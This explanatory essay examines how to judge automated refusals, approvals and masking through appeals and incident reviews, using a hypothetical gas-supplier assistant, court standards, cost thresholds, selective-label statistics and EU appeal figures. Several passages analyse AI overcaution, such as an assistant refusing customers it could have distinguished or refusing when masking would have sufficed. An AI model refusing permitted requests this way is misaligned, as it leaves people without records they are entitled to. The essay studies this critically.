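# Judging automated refusals, approvals and masking from appeals and incident reviews

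## What it means for an automated decision to be reasonable

Companies and public bodies now use software to make many decisions that a clerk, a moderator or a security officer used to make. An AI system may decline a question, take down a post, approve a payment, or black out the names in a document before sending it on. Most of these decisions are reviewed only if a person affected by one asks for a second review, which is an appeal, or if the organisation holds an incident retrospective. In a retrospective, the organisation goes back over a harm or near miss to work out what happened, why, and which decisions contributed. Reviewers in both cases need a standard for judging the decision, and whether it turned out well is an obvious but poor one.

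Suppose a gas supplier uses an assistant, a chat program built on a language model, to answer requests for customer records. The requests come from customers, the supplier's own analysts, and strangers. The supplier's rule is that customers may have their own record in full, analysts may have records with the names hidden, and nobody else may have any records.

The assistant can refuse, approve or mask. A refusal is a decision to decline a request, block an action, remove content or deny access. Here, the assistant sends nothing. An approval is a decision to allow a request, action, post or access, including a decision to leave up a reported post. Here, the assistant sends the full record. Masking is a decision to hide part of something, such as the names in a record or an image behind a warning screen, and release the rest.

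Refusals, approvals and masking can each go wrong in two ways. A refusal is wrong if the rule called for releasing either the full record or a masked one. An approval is wrong if the requester should have received nothing, or only the record without names. Masking can hide too much or too little, even within the same document. For example, an analyst might get a table without the postcodes she was entitled to, or the assistant might blank the name field but leave the customer's name in the engineer's notes.

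A decision is wrong if it misapplied the rule in force to the actual facts. It is reasonable if the information the system had, and the rules and stakes at the time, supported it, whatever happened afterwards. Both right and wrong decisions can therefore be reasonable or unreasonable.

| | Reasonable | Unreasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Not wrong | The requester passes the identity check and is the customer. The assistant sends the record. | The assistant skips the identity check and sends the record. The requester happens to be the customer. |
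| Wrong | A thief who has the customer's password and phone passes every check. The assistant sends the record. | The requester fails the identity check. The assistant sends the record anyway, to a stranger. |

A reviewer who judges by results will blame the assistant for giving a record to a thief who passed every check, but will never hear about a skipped check that did no harm, even though skipping checks will eventually give a record to a stranger. A refusal can also be reasonable but wrong. If a customer mistypes her date of birth three times, it is reasonable for the assistant to turn her away, even though the record is hers.

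Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, treats a model's behavior as reasonable if the model acts on a sensible interpretation of the information it has, "even if that information later proves false". If a user lies to get help, the document places part of the responsibility for the resulting harm on the user.

### Judging from the decider's position

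Courts have long had to judge decisions this way, and *Graham v. Connor* (1989), a US Supreme Court case about police force, gives one of the clearest explanations of how. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, felt an insulin reaction coming on and hurried into a shop for orange juice, but saw the queue and hurried out again. A police officer named Connor found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was riding in. Other officers arrived, handcuffed Graham and ignored his friend's explanation. Graham suffered a broken foot and other injuries. The officers let him go once Connor learned that nothing had happened in the shop.

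The Court's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, requires judges to take the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene and to set aside the "20/20 vision of hindsight". Police who have probable cause for an arrest do not violate the Fourth Amendment if they arrest the wrong person, so such an arrest belongs in the wrong-but-reasonable cell of the table. The officer's motives, good or bad, do not count. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to apply this test, without deciding whether these officers had acted reasonably.

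The rule excludes information learned after a decision, whether it would count for or against the person who made it. FLETC's *The “No 20/20 Hindsight” Rule*, a training page from the US government's law-enforcement academy, points out that the all-clear from the shop could not count against Connor for what he did before he heard it. Learning the next day that Graham had a violent criminal record would not have counted in Connor's favour either. Similarly, if the gas supplier refuses a request without any grounds, the refusal does not become reasonable when the requester later turns out to be a fraudster.

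In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how far back to look when judging a decision from the decider's position. An officer had jumped onto the doorsill of a moving car and, two seconds later, fired the first of two shots, killing the driver. The lower courts had looked only at those two seconds. The Court held unanimously that the inquiry has no time limit and is based on the facts the officer knew at the time, including what he had learned earlier in the encounter. It did not decide whether an officer's own part in creating the danger should count against him.

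That open question matters a lot when software makes the decision. Suppose the assistant sends a record to someone who merely claims to be the customer, because the supplier never connected the assistant to the identity check. The approval may look defensible if it is judged only on what the assistant had to work with. The unreasonable decision was the supplier's, months earlier, when it left the identity check unconnected.

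Scholars disagree about how much of the human standard carries over. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, argues that it offers useful guidance because AI systems are moving into areas where human behaviour has set the norm. Part of it transfers easily. The test in *Graham* ignores motive, so nobody has to settle whether a program intends anything. The standard's open-endedness also transfers. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) explains that a speed limit is a rule, whereas a shop's duty to clean up a spill within a reasonable time is a standard, and how long other shops take does not settle what is reasonable. Likewise, a supplier cannot defend its assistant just by showing that every other supplier's assistant behaves the same way. *Operational Agency* (2026), a law paper on fault in AI systems, cites an old court warning that a whole trade may have been too slow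 to adopt new devices.

The analogy also fails in the comparison with other deciders. Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, observes that ordinary people set too low a bar for tasks on which software should outperform them, while many fields have too few algorithms to form a baseline of their own. He would call an algorithm negligent if it injures people more often than humans and AI systems, taken together, do at the same task. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) presents this as a middle ground between fault and strict liability (liability without fault) that spares courts from inquiring into how the system works. In Corporate Crime Reporter's interview *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, he was asked whether a firm would escape liability when its self-driving car malfunctions and kills someone, provided the cars as a whole beat the baseline. He answered yes. Because his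 test measures a system's overall record, a reviewer can't use it to judge a single contested decision.

Foreseeability is also harder to judge for software than for a human officer, where a court can ask what a sensible officer would have seen coming. *Operational Agency* draws on the legal scholars Selbst and Chagal-Feferkorn, who would tie foreseeability to what the algorithm itself can predict or process. That test could be stricter than the human one, because the assistant can quickly compare a request with a million earlier ones, or laxer, because it can miss an oddity that any clerk would catch. Haste is also a weaker excuse for the assistant than for police. *Graham* makes allowance for police who must decide quickly in tense situations, but the supplier could usually have let the assistant hold a doubtful request for a person to read.

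The most consequential difference is that an officer makes one stop, while the assistant gives the same response to all requests it can't distinguish. We can therefore use both the rate of harm and the total harm from its decisions in calculations.

### When refusing is worth it

Consider requests that reach the supplier from an e-mail address not yet on file. Say that 2% of them come from impostors, and that sending a record to an impostor does harm costing 1,000 units. The other 98% come from real customers, and refusing one of them needlessly costs 5 units in lost time and annoyance. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the assistant can only approve or refuse, the average cost per request is:

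- approve: 0.02 × 1,000 = 20
- refuse: 0.98 × 5 = 4.9

Refusing is cheaper by a factor of four, so it is reasonable, although 98% of the people refused were harmless.

Suppose p is the share of requests that are harmful, H is the loss from approving a harmful request, and C is the loss from refusing a harmless one. Refusing every request has a lower expected loss than approving every request when p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p > C / (C + H). With C = 5 and H = 1,000, the threshold is 5 / 1,005, or about 0.5%, so refusing every request is justified if roughly one in 200 comes from an impostor.

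Medicine has used the same formula for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, under which a doctor treats the patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + benefit/harm). If stopping an impostor has a benefit of 1,000 and turning away a customer has a harm of 5, the threshold is 1/201, the same half a percent.

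How likely fraud must be to justify refusing a purchase depends on the stakes. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a credit-card example. Approving a fraudulent purchase loses the bank the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing a legitimate purchase costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 purchase only if the chance of fraud is above about 23%, but a $1,000 purchase if the chance is above about 4%. Elkan notes that it can be rational to refuse a large transaction "even if the transaction is most likely legitimate".

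The answer depends on estimates, so it helps to check how wrong they can be before it changes. At 2% impostors, refusing remains the better choice until the harm from giving an impostor the record falls below 245 units, so the supplier could have overstated that harm fourfold without changing the answer. The harm from a needless refusal could also be about four times the estimate, since the answer changes only when it rises above roughly 20 units. For a customer who needs the record today to stop a disconnection, it may well be above 20.

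Real refusals also distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones less accurately than the example suggests. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) examined how attaching an image to a request changes whether AI models refuse it. When 1% of requests were harmful, a harmful response had to be 280 to 670 times worse than a false refusal before the added refusals did more good than harm. The simple formula gives 99 at that rate. This gap would arise if the image added several times more refusals per harmless request than per harmful one. The paper draws no conclusion about overall welfare, and it notes that such calculations leave out degrees of harm, partial compliance, and the fact that refused users often get the answer elsewhere.

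Masking is a form of partial compliance, and it can do less harm than refusing. Suppose the assistant can send the record with the address and account number hidden, and that this reduces the harm from an impostor to 50 units and harms a real customer by only 1. The expected harm of masking is then 0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × 1, or about 2 units per request, compared with 4.9 for refusing. A refusal that was reasonable when approval was the only alternative becomes hard to defend once masking is available. Anthropic's list of overcautious failings includes not considering alternatives to outright refusal in borderline cases.

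Not everyone would accept average cost as the meaning of "reasonable". American negligence law has a similar test, the Hand Formula, which requires a precaution when it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) notes that the formula concerns efficiency rather than social expectation, and that many legal tests of reasonableness mix the two. A policy of refusing everyone from one neighbourhood might have a low average cost and still fail any public test of fairness. Cost is better treated as one requirement of a reasonable decision than as the whole standard.

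### The policy and the single case

When applied to 1,000 requests from new addresses, the refusal policy turns away 980 real customers at a cost of 4,900 units and prevents 20 thefts that would have cost 20,000. An auditor who samples fifty of the refused requests at random will find about forty-nine harmless ones. A sound policy produces this result under these conditions, so many harmless refusals do not by themselves show that the policy was bad.

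Someone challenging the refusal has to show that impostors were rarer than the supplier had grounds to think, that a needless refusal did more harm than assumed, that masking would have been enough, or that the assistant could have told the customers apart. The last of these is often the most promising. Suppose half the requests come from a phone number already on file, and only 0.1% of that half are impostors, against 3.9% of the rest, so the overall rate is still 2%. Approving the half with a known number causes an average loss of 1 unit per request, while refusing it would cause a loss of 5. Approving that half and refusing the rest lowers the average loss to about 2.9 units, from 4.9 if everyone is refused. If the assistant could have used the phone number, refusing everyone was unreasonable, even with an overall impostor rate of 2%. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that doctors must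 decide about an individual from group data, because nobody can know in advance how that patient will respond. The argument in a contested case is therefore usually about which group the person belonged to.

Anthropic asks its models to think in these terms by imagining a thousand people sending the same message. A question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed is probably fine to answer, since most people who ask are curious or careful and the facts are easy to find. For some tasks, Anthropic wants the model to refuse even if only one user in a million could use the answer to cause harm. Under the formula above, this means treating that harm as about a million times worse than a needless refusal. Anthropic also warns against assuming that an unhelpful response is automatically safe.

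To judge a policy, a reviewer asks whether its downsides were defensible across everyone it affected. To judge a single decision, the reviewer mostly takes the policy as given and asks whether the system followed it and whether anything visible at the time suggested that this request should have been handled differently. The two judgments can differ. A customer with a known phone number who was refused under a policy that should have let her through has a good complaint, even if the policy saved money overall.

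Reviewers also need to know which policy they are applying, because sensible policies conflict. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) rates requests by how much they would contribute to an attack, the risk of that attack, the technical skill involved, the benefit to defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for such things. It then applies three example policies to the ratings. One kind of request, which has medium risk and significant defensive benefit but is quite uncommon among legitimate users, is approved under one policy and refused under the other two. A reviewer who applies a policy other than the one in force will mistake differences between the policies for errors in the decisions.

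### What reaches a reviewer

An appeal starts when the customer learns that the assistant has refused her request and, ideally, why. She asks for a review, usually before a deadline, and may add an explanation or a document. The reviewer, a person or another system, gets her request, the original decision, the rule behind it and anything she has added. The reviewer then upholds, reverses or partly changes the decision and tells her the result.

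New evidence in an appeal makes the outcome hard to interpret. If a woman who was refused a record appeals with a copy of her passport and the reviewer releases the record, the reversal shows that she was entitled to it, but not that the assistant should have known this without the passport.

An incident retrospective starts from harm or a near miss, such as the supplier discovering that a stranger has a customer's record. Staff first stop any further loss and save the evidence, including whatever the activity log (the system's record of its inputs, outputs and steps) contains. They then build a timeline, work out which decisions contributed and why each seemed right or went unexamined, and decide what to change. A reviewer gets far more detail than an appeal provides, but already knows the case ended badly, and experimenters have measured how such knowledge distorts judgement. The file also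 leaves out the thousands of similar approvals that ended well, and without them nobody can tell whether the assistant took a bad risk or a good one that failed.

Appeals and incident reviews also draw on different decisions. Appeals mostly reveal wrongful refusals, because a refused customer knows about the refusal, suffers its consequences and has a reason to object. Somebody who got what they asked for does not appeal, and a customer whose record went to a thief cannot appeal a decision she has never heard of. Incident reviews mostly reveal wrongful approvals, because an approval can lead to a series of visible harms, while someone who is needlessly refused typically gives up or tries elsewhere.

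There are exceptions in both directions. On a social platform, a user who reported a post can see that the post is still up and may be able to appeal the approval. And if the assistant refuses to tell an emergency crew who lives at a house with a gas leak, the refusal becomes an incident. An incident review would have to fault the supplier's rule, though, since the assistant applied it correctly.

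The contents of the files therefore depend heavily on the policy. If the supplier refuses all 1,000 requests from new addresses, up to 980 customers have grounds for appeal and no impostor gets a record. If it approves them all, nobody has a refusal to appeal, and up to 20 thefts may come to light. A supplier can therefore have no incidents while refusing far too many requests, or no appeals while approving far too many. Masking can lead to both appeals and incidents. The analyst can see that the postcodes are missing and complain, but the customer whose name stayed in the engineer's notes will probably find out only if someone misuses it.

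## What a count of successful appeals can and cannot prove

The share of appeals that succeed does not show how often a gas supplier's assistant is wrong, even though the appeal file is often the only place where anyone has checked its decisions. A supplier that reversed 30% of the refusals its customers appealed cannot conclude from this that 30% of all its refusals are wrong, or that it does better than a rival that reversed 50%.

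Take two systems that each refuse 10,000 requests, with invented figures for the rest:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 200 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 100 | 1,000 |
| Refusals overturned | 50 | 300 |
| Overturn rate (overturned ÷ appeals) | 50% | 30% |
| Error rate (wrong ÷ all refusals) | 2% | 10% |

System A can have a higher overturn rate than system B even though B makes five times as many mistakes. This could easily happen if appealing to A requires posting a form and a copy of a document, which only people with a strong case will bother to do, while B has a button that people press without much thought. The overturn rate then depends more on who appeals than on how accurate the refusals are.

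Dividing the overturned refusals by all refusals gives 0.5% for A and 3% for B. This ranks them correctly, but only by luck. If B hid its appeal button so well that only 20 people won a reversal, its figure would fall to 0.2%, below A's, even though it would still have 1,000 wrong refusals.

### Why nobody knows about the other cases

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A label here is the checked answer for a case, and the labels are selective because earlier decisions determine which cases get one. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant will fail to return only if the judge releases him. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem as a student advising a company on automating small loans. He could look up whether someone repaid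 if the loan officers had approved them and an AI system would have turned them down, but not if the officers had turned them down and the system would have approved them, because no loan had been made.

One response is to work out the best and worst cases. D'Amour explains how to bound a system's performance by assuming first that all the unseen borrowers would have defaulted, then that all would have repaid. We can do the same with appeals. Suppose the appeal reviewers were always right. They found 50 wrong refusals and 50 correct ones by System A, and nobody reviewed the other 9,900, so the total number of wrong refusals could be anything from 50 to 9,950. For System B the range is 300 to 9,300, so the appeal records alone can't show which system is better.

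Narrowing these ranges requires assumptions about which cases people contest. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains an exact answer by assuming that the records explain which cases have a label and that every kind of case had some chance of getting one. The paper obtains only a range if the decision maker saw things that the records leave out. Appeals usually violate both assumptions. The customer knows whether the account is hers, which may be why she appeals, and the supplier has no record of what she knows. Someone who never learns of the refusal has no chance of appealing it. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often cannot deal with selective labels, so even complete records may not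 be enough.

Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias, which arises when doctors confirm the diagnosis mainly in patients whose test looked abnormal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through a hypothetical example in which 500 people are scanned. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. It looks normal in the other 400, of whom 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Counting only people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers (91%) and correctly cleared 35 of 60 people without cancer (58%).

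The usual correction scales each group up to its full size. If 50 of the 75 biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, about 67 of all 100 people with abnormal scans have it. If 5 of the 40 biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, about 50 of all 400 people with normal scans have it too. The scan therefore caught 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%, and cleared 350 of 383 healthy people, or 91%. The uncorrected figures reversed this, making the scan look good at finding cancer and poor at clearing healthy people.

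The correction depends heavily on those five missed cancers. If the 40 biopsies had found two instead of five, the corrected share of cancers caught would be 77% rather than 57%, and if they had found one, it would be 87%. Cronin and Vickers also looked at a published study which reported that a cervical cancer test caught 100% of cases after correction. A single missed case would have cut that figure to 70%.

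A supplier that tried to estimate its wrongful approvals from the few that come to light would face the same problem, and probably a worse one, because the standard correction assumes that only the test result affects who gets a biopsy, while people appeal or report for many reasons. Researchers overlook the problem fairly often. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had verification bias that the investigators had not recognised.

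### Successful appeals as a minimum

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) avoids this problem by calculating the minimum number of a platform's removals that must have been wrong, instead of estimating the total. All three authors work at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and moderates content on both. The paper is purely theoretical and uses no data from Meta or anyone else. Anyone can repeat the arithmetic, so the authors' employer makes no difference to it, but it is a reason for more caution about their practical claims, such as that platforms could run these checks without much burden.

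If every reversal on appeal identifies a different wrongful removal, the number of reversals is at most the number of wrongful removals, including those nobody appealed. The people who appeal may be unusually angry or well informed, which affects how far the number of reversals falls short of the number of wrongful removals but cannot make it exceed that number. System B's 300 reversals prove that it made at least 300 wrong refusals, and it actually made 1,000.

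For each reversal to identify a different wrongful removal, four conditions have to hold:

- **Same cohort.** Every reversal must concern one of the removals in the count. A platform that compares March's reversals with March's removals breaks this condition, because some of those reversals will concern posts it removed in January.
- **One reversal per decision.** If a database lists the same restored post twice, it counts once.
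- **Same evidence and standard.** The second reviewer must see what the system saw and apply the same version of the rule, just as strictly. If the user supplies something new, the review is a new decision.
- **A competent second review.** A reversal must mean that the removal really did break the platform's own rule.

The last condition matters in one direction only. A reviewer who wrongly rejects appeals makes R smaller, which leaves the minimum lower than it could have been but still true. The harm comes from reversals that should not count. If these make up a share ε of all reversals, the bound becomes:

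F ≥ (1 − ε)R

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a platform that removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals on appeal. The platform had set an error budget in advance, under which at most 3% of its removals could be wrong. If all the reversals are genuine, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong and the platform exceeded its budget. It can have stayed within budget only if at most 30,000 reversals are genuine, which means at least 17,000 of the 47,000 are spurious. The break-even value of ε, the share of reversals that are spurious, is therefore 36.2%.

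The break-even value is useful because it doesn't require knowing ε. Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing it with the finding, so that readers can decide whether a platform is likely to be wrong about more than a third of the appeals it grants. A platform that wants to measure ε can have reviewers re-examine a sample of granted appeals without telling them the outcomes. It would have to measure ε separately for different kinds of content, or justify not doing so, because an average of 10% could hide a much higher share in one language or policy area.

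The count also works before all the appeals are in, because reversals only accumulate. Once they pass the budget, no later appeal can undo the finding. A platform that eventually reaches 47,000 reversals would pass a budget of 30,000 after about 64% of them had arrived, and one that reaches 150,000 would pass it after 20%. Checking the count every day does not create the false alarms that repeated statistical testing can, because the bound involves no sampling.

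The finding depends on what the platform promised. If the platform set 3% beforehand as its target for this batch of removals, it missed the target. If 3% was a long-run average or an aspiration, the reversals show only that this batch exceeded it.

Agarwal and colleagues also suggest treating any breach first as a sign that the records don't match, which they consider the most likely explanation. Their example is a table of restored posts that mixes successful appeals with posts the platform restored in bulk, such as after withdrawing a faulty classifier. The bulk restorations may have nothing to do with the removals in the count. If the platform can't separate the two, its problem is that it can't say which removals its published accuracy figure describes.

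### Reports of posts left up

Leaving up a reported post is an approval, and appeals against removals provide no evidence about approvals. User reports can reveal some of the wrong ones. If a user reports a post that the system left up, and the platform then agrees on the same evidence that the post broke the rule, the system missed a violation. With C confirmed misses, the true number of misses is at least C, or at least (1 − δ)C if a share δ of the confirmations were not genuine.

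This puts a ceiling on recall, the share of all rule-breaking posts that the system removed. If T is the number of correct removals:

recall ≤ T / (T + (1 − δ)C)

Agarwal and colleagues add 140,000 confirmed misses to their million removals. Nobody knows T exactly, and the ceiling rises with T, so a valid ceiling needs a figure for T that is certainly not too low. The crudest choice is to suppose that all million removals were correct:

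1,000,000 / 1,140,000 = 87.72%

Subtracting the 47,000 reversed removals leaves at most 953,000 correct ones and lowers the ceiling on recall to 87.19%. Using an audit that puts the share of correct removals at no more than 98.76% gives a ceiling of 87.58%. A platform that had promised 95% recall would have missed its target under all three calculations. Even under the crudest, which counts every removal as correct, about 62% of the confirmed misses would have to be wrong before 95% became possible.

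Using an audit's best estimate for T would be a mistake, because it can put the supposed ceiling on recall below the true recall. Suppose a system makes 100 removals, all correct, and misses 5 posts. Its recall is 100/105, or 95.24%. If an audit sample puts the share of correct removals at only 95%, the calculated ceiling is 95/100, or 95%.

Unlike the reversal bound, the ceiling is valid only if T includes every correct removal of this kind of content, whichever part of the platform made it. Large platforms have several systems that remove posts. Suppose a separate upload filter had correctly removed another two million posts. The ceiling would then be 3,000,000 / 3,140,000, or 95.5%, and would no longer show that the platform missed its target. A platform therefore has to list all its removal systems before it publishes a ceiling. It should also track the raw number of confirmed misses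 alongside their ratio to removals, because the ratio rises if removals fall for a harmless reason, such as fewer people posting banned material.

### Why an audit makes a poor alarm

Many platforms also run audits, in which experts review a random sample of decisions. Agarwal and colleagues report that the first check they built doesn't work. It raised an alarm if users had won more reversals than the number of wrongful removals estimated from the audit.

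An audit gives an estimate with a margin of error. Suppose experts review 2,000 of the million removals and find that 3% were wrong. The audit's upper limit might then be about 37,500 wrongful removals. Statisticians set such limits so that the true number exceeds them in at most, say, 2.5% of audits.

The alarm goes off if genuine reversals exceed the audit's upper limit on wrongful removals. Genuine reversals can never outnumber wrongful removals, so this can happen only if the number of wrongful removals is itself above the limit, which occurs in at most 2.5% of audits, however bad the system is. For example, if wrongful removals rise from 30,000 to 150,000, the upper limit from a valid audit will rise to around 166,000. There can be at most 150,000 genuine reversals, so the alarm will not go off even though wrongful removals have increased fivefold.

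If the comparison does raise an alarm, the measurement is probably at fault. The audit may have sampled the wrong removals, or the appeals team may be counting reversals made out of goodwill as errors. The comparison is useful for finding such faults, but it tests the records and the audit rather than the system. A target is a better standard for judging the system because it doesn't change when the system gets worse.

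Comparing the reversals with the audit's central estimate, instead of its upper limit, would make the result sensitive to quality, but it would give a false alarm about half the time when the two true figures are equal. Running the upper-limit comparison many times also makes at least one false alarm more likely. If each comparison had the full 2.5% chance of a false alarm and the comparisons were independent, a platform that checked 20 kinds of content would have a 39.7% chance of at least one.

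### What breaks the bound, and what silences it

New evidence is among the things that can produce a false finding by adding reversals that should not count. It may soon play a part in more appeals. In October 2025, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) announced a preliminary view that Meta did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. Facebook and Instagram users could not explain their appeals or attach supporting material. Meta has since committed to adding a text box and up to three attachments to its EU appeals within four months, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

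This should make appeals fairer but the count of reversals harder to use. When users can't add an explanation, an appeal comes close to a second look at the same evidence. Once they can attach a licence or explain a joke, some reversals will rest on facts that the original system never had. Suppose 20,000 of the 47,000 reversals depended on an attachment. Only the other 27,000 would then count towards the bound. That is 2.7% of the removals, which is within the 3% budget. A platform can tell the two kinds of reversal apart by having reviewers record whether they would have reversed the decision without the new material.

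A platform may also restore a post it was right to remove, because the user is a good customer, the removal caused bad publicity, or the platform has since relaxed the rule. Some platforms may tell appeal reviewers to restore a post whenever they are in doubt, without giving the system and its auditors the same instruction. Agarwal and colleagues exclude such platforms from their method, since almost every close call would count as an error.

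Other factors reduce the number of reversals, which leaves the bound true but can make it too low to be useful. The appeal reviewers learned the rules from the same manual as the people who trained and audited the system. If the manual misstates a policy, the system will remove harmless posts, the reviewers will uphold the removals, and the auditors will mark them as correct. Agarwal and colleagues do not claim to know whether such shared mistakes hide more errors than mistaken reversals add.

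A platform can also lower the bound by granting fewer appeals. If it grants half as many, the 47,000 reversals become 23,500, or 2.35% of removals, and the bound no longer shows that the platform missed its target, even though it has corrected no additional wrongful removals. A fall in successful appeals could therefore mean that the system improved, that fewer people appealed, or that reviewers became harder to persuade. Because the platform controls the appeal standard and how it groups its decisions, Agarwal and colleagues want someone outside the platform to set both in advance.

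A platform can also avoid a finding by setting a generous error target. System B's 300 reversals in 10,000 refusals don't exceed a 3% target, so they produce no finding, although 10% of its refusals are wrong. They would exceed a 2% target, and that finding would hold unless at least a third of the reversals were spurious. European rules don't require platforms to declare a target beforehand. If a platform defines accuracy as the share of decisions not overturned, using reversals to check its accuracy is circular.

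### No finding is not a pass

In some cases the check could never have detected too many errors. If users could appeal only 25,000 of the million removals, reversals could not exceed 2.5% of removals even if every removal were wrong, so they would always stay within a 3% budget. Masking can have the same problem, because people who can't tell that a passage is missing won't ask for it back.

Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to report such results as uninformative, and to decide before looking at the data the minimum reach a check needs to avoid that label. If the check could have found a breach but did not, they would report only that it found no contradiction. Neither result shows that the removals were good, since System A and System B would both pass with a 3% budget although only one of them should.

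The protection is also uneven. If speakers of one language rarely appeal, the platform can wrongly remove many of their posts before the count reveals it. The bound cannot show discrimination either, because that requires comparing how the system treats different groups, and reversal counts partly reflect how often each group complains.

### What random checks add

Learning about the cases nobody contested requires reviewing some of them, and the simplest way to choose them is at random. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from a professional association for moderation staff, describes sampling as a common way to measure quality. If an auditor reviews 500 random refusals from each of the two systems, she should find about 10 wrong ones from A and about 50 from B. The margins of error are roughly 1 percentage point for A and 3 for B, so even this small audit will almost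 certainly show that B's refusals are wrong more often.

She can also build on the appeals that reviewers have already decided. Suppose those decisions were all correct. B's appeals then account for 300 of its wrong refusals, and the other 700 are among the 9,000 refusals that nobody appealed. A random 500 of those 9,000 should contain about 39 wrong ones. Scaling up gives about 700, and adding the 300 gives 1,000, with a margin of about 200 either way. This is the same scaling that Cronin and Vickers describe, but it is more reliable here because the auditor, rather than the people affected, chose which cases to check.

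Comparing successful appeals with the errors found by an audit gives too low an estimate of the total number of errors. The method assumes that if half the errors in the audit had also led to successful appeals, then appeals catch half of all errors, and the total is twice the number of reversals. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish and counting how many turn up in the next net. Agarwal and colleagues reject the method here because an obvious mistake is more likely both to provoke an appeal and to be noticed by an auditor, while subtle mistakes escape both.

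Random audits also have weaknesses. Auditors may miss the same errors as the system, in which case a larger sample only makes the wrong estimate more precise. Small markets may not have enough decisions to sample. Even in large markets, audits can miss rare errors. If one approval in 10,000 sends a record to a thief, a random sample of 500 approvals has about a 95% chance of including no such case.

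Randomly assigning requests to different systems can also help. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that a randomised trial can reveal the difference in accuracy between two decision processes, even though nobody sees what would have happened in the refused cases. They studied human judges with and without AI advice, but the same reasoning applies here. Suppose the supplier randomly sends 10,000 requests to one assistant and 10,000 to another. The strict assistant refuses 400 more requests than the lenient one and lets through 30 impostors instead of 50. Each assistant should have received about the same number of impostors, so the strict one stopped about 20 more. About 380 of its extra refusals must therefore have been of real customers.

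With the costs used earlier, 1,000 units for a record sent to an impostor and 5 for a needless refusal, the strict assistant saves about 20,000 units by sending fewer records to impostors and loses about 1,900 through extra needless refusals. The supplier has learned this without investigating any refusals, but it needs the thefts to be discovered, and it still doesn't know how many impostors or customers either assistant refused in total.

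### Wrong removals and unreasonable ones

Agarwal and colleagues call a removal wrongful if it conflicts with the platform's own rule, given the evidence the system had. This definition doesn't cover every removal that was wrong about the facts. If the customer who mistyped her date of birth proves who she is only on appeal, the count correctly excludes her case because the system didn't have that proof when it made its decision.

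Reversals by a second reviewer who had the same file and applied the same rule are better evidence of unreasonable decisions than ordinary overturn figures. But the reviewer may have had ten minutes to decide when the system had a fraction of a second, and some cases are close enough that two careful people would disagree. A count of these reversals gives a close call the same weight as a clear mistake. It also gives a removed holiday photo the same weight as a removed flood warning, although whether a decision was reasonable depends partly on the stakes.

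The count also doesn't test the rule itself. Suppose the supplier instructs both its assistant and its appeal reviewers to refuse every request from a new e-mail address. Of the 1,000 people refused in the earlier example, 980 were real customers. If all 980 appealed without new evidence, the reviewers would uphold every refusal, and R would be zero whether or not the rule was sensible.

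## Appeals against content decisions on large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires large online platforms to publish how many users contest their decisions and how often those users win. The Act covers refusals, such as removing a post or suspending an account, and approvals, such as leaving up a reported post.

Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, a user can complain to the platform that made the decision. Software may have made that decision, but the Act forbids platforms from deciding the complaint by automated means alone. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), a parliamentary question from January 2026, asks the Commission how it enforces that ban.

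Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent outside body certified by a national regulator. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, count eleven of these bodies. All are free for users, and the platform bears the cost whoever wins. Their decisions do not bind the platform, which only has to engage with them in good faith. Users don't have to complain to the platform first, so only some disputes have had a second look before they reach an outside body.

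Article 15 requires platforms to report how many complaints they received, how many decisions they reversed, and how accurate their automated tools are.

### What platforms reverse when users complain

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through internal complaints and that platforms reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Neither percentage separates decisions made by software from those made by people.

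Platforms have since filed reports for the second half of 2025, the first to use a common EU template. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculates from these reports that the largest platforms decided 45.3 million internal complaints in those six months and fully or partly reversed 39.1% of the contested decisions. This doesn't establish a rise from the Commission's 30%, because Maynard's total includes marketplaces, which reverse a far larger share of decisions than social networks do (93.5% at SHEIN, 90.3% at Google Shopping), and the Commission doesn't list the services behind its figure.

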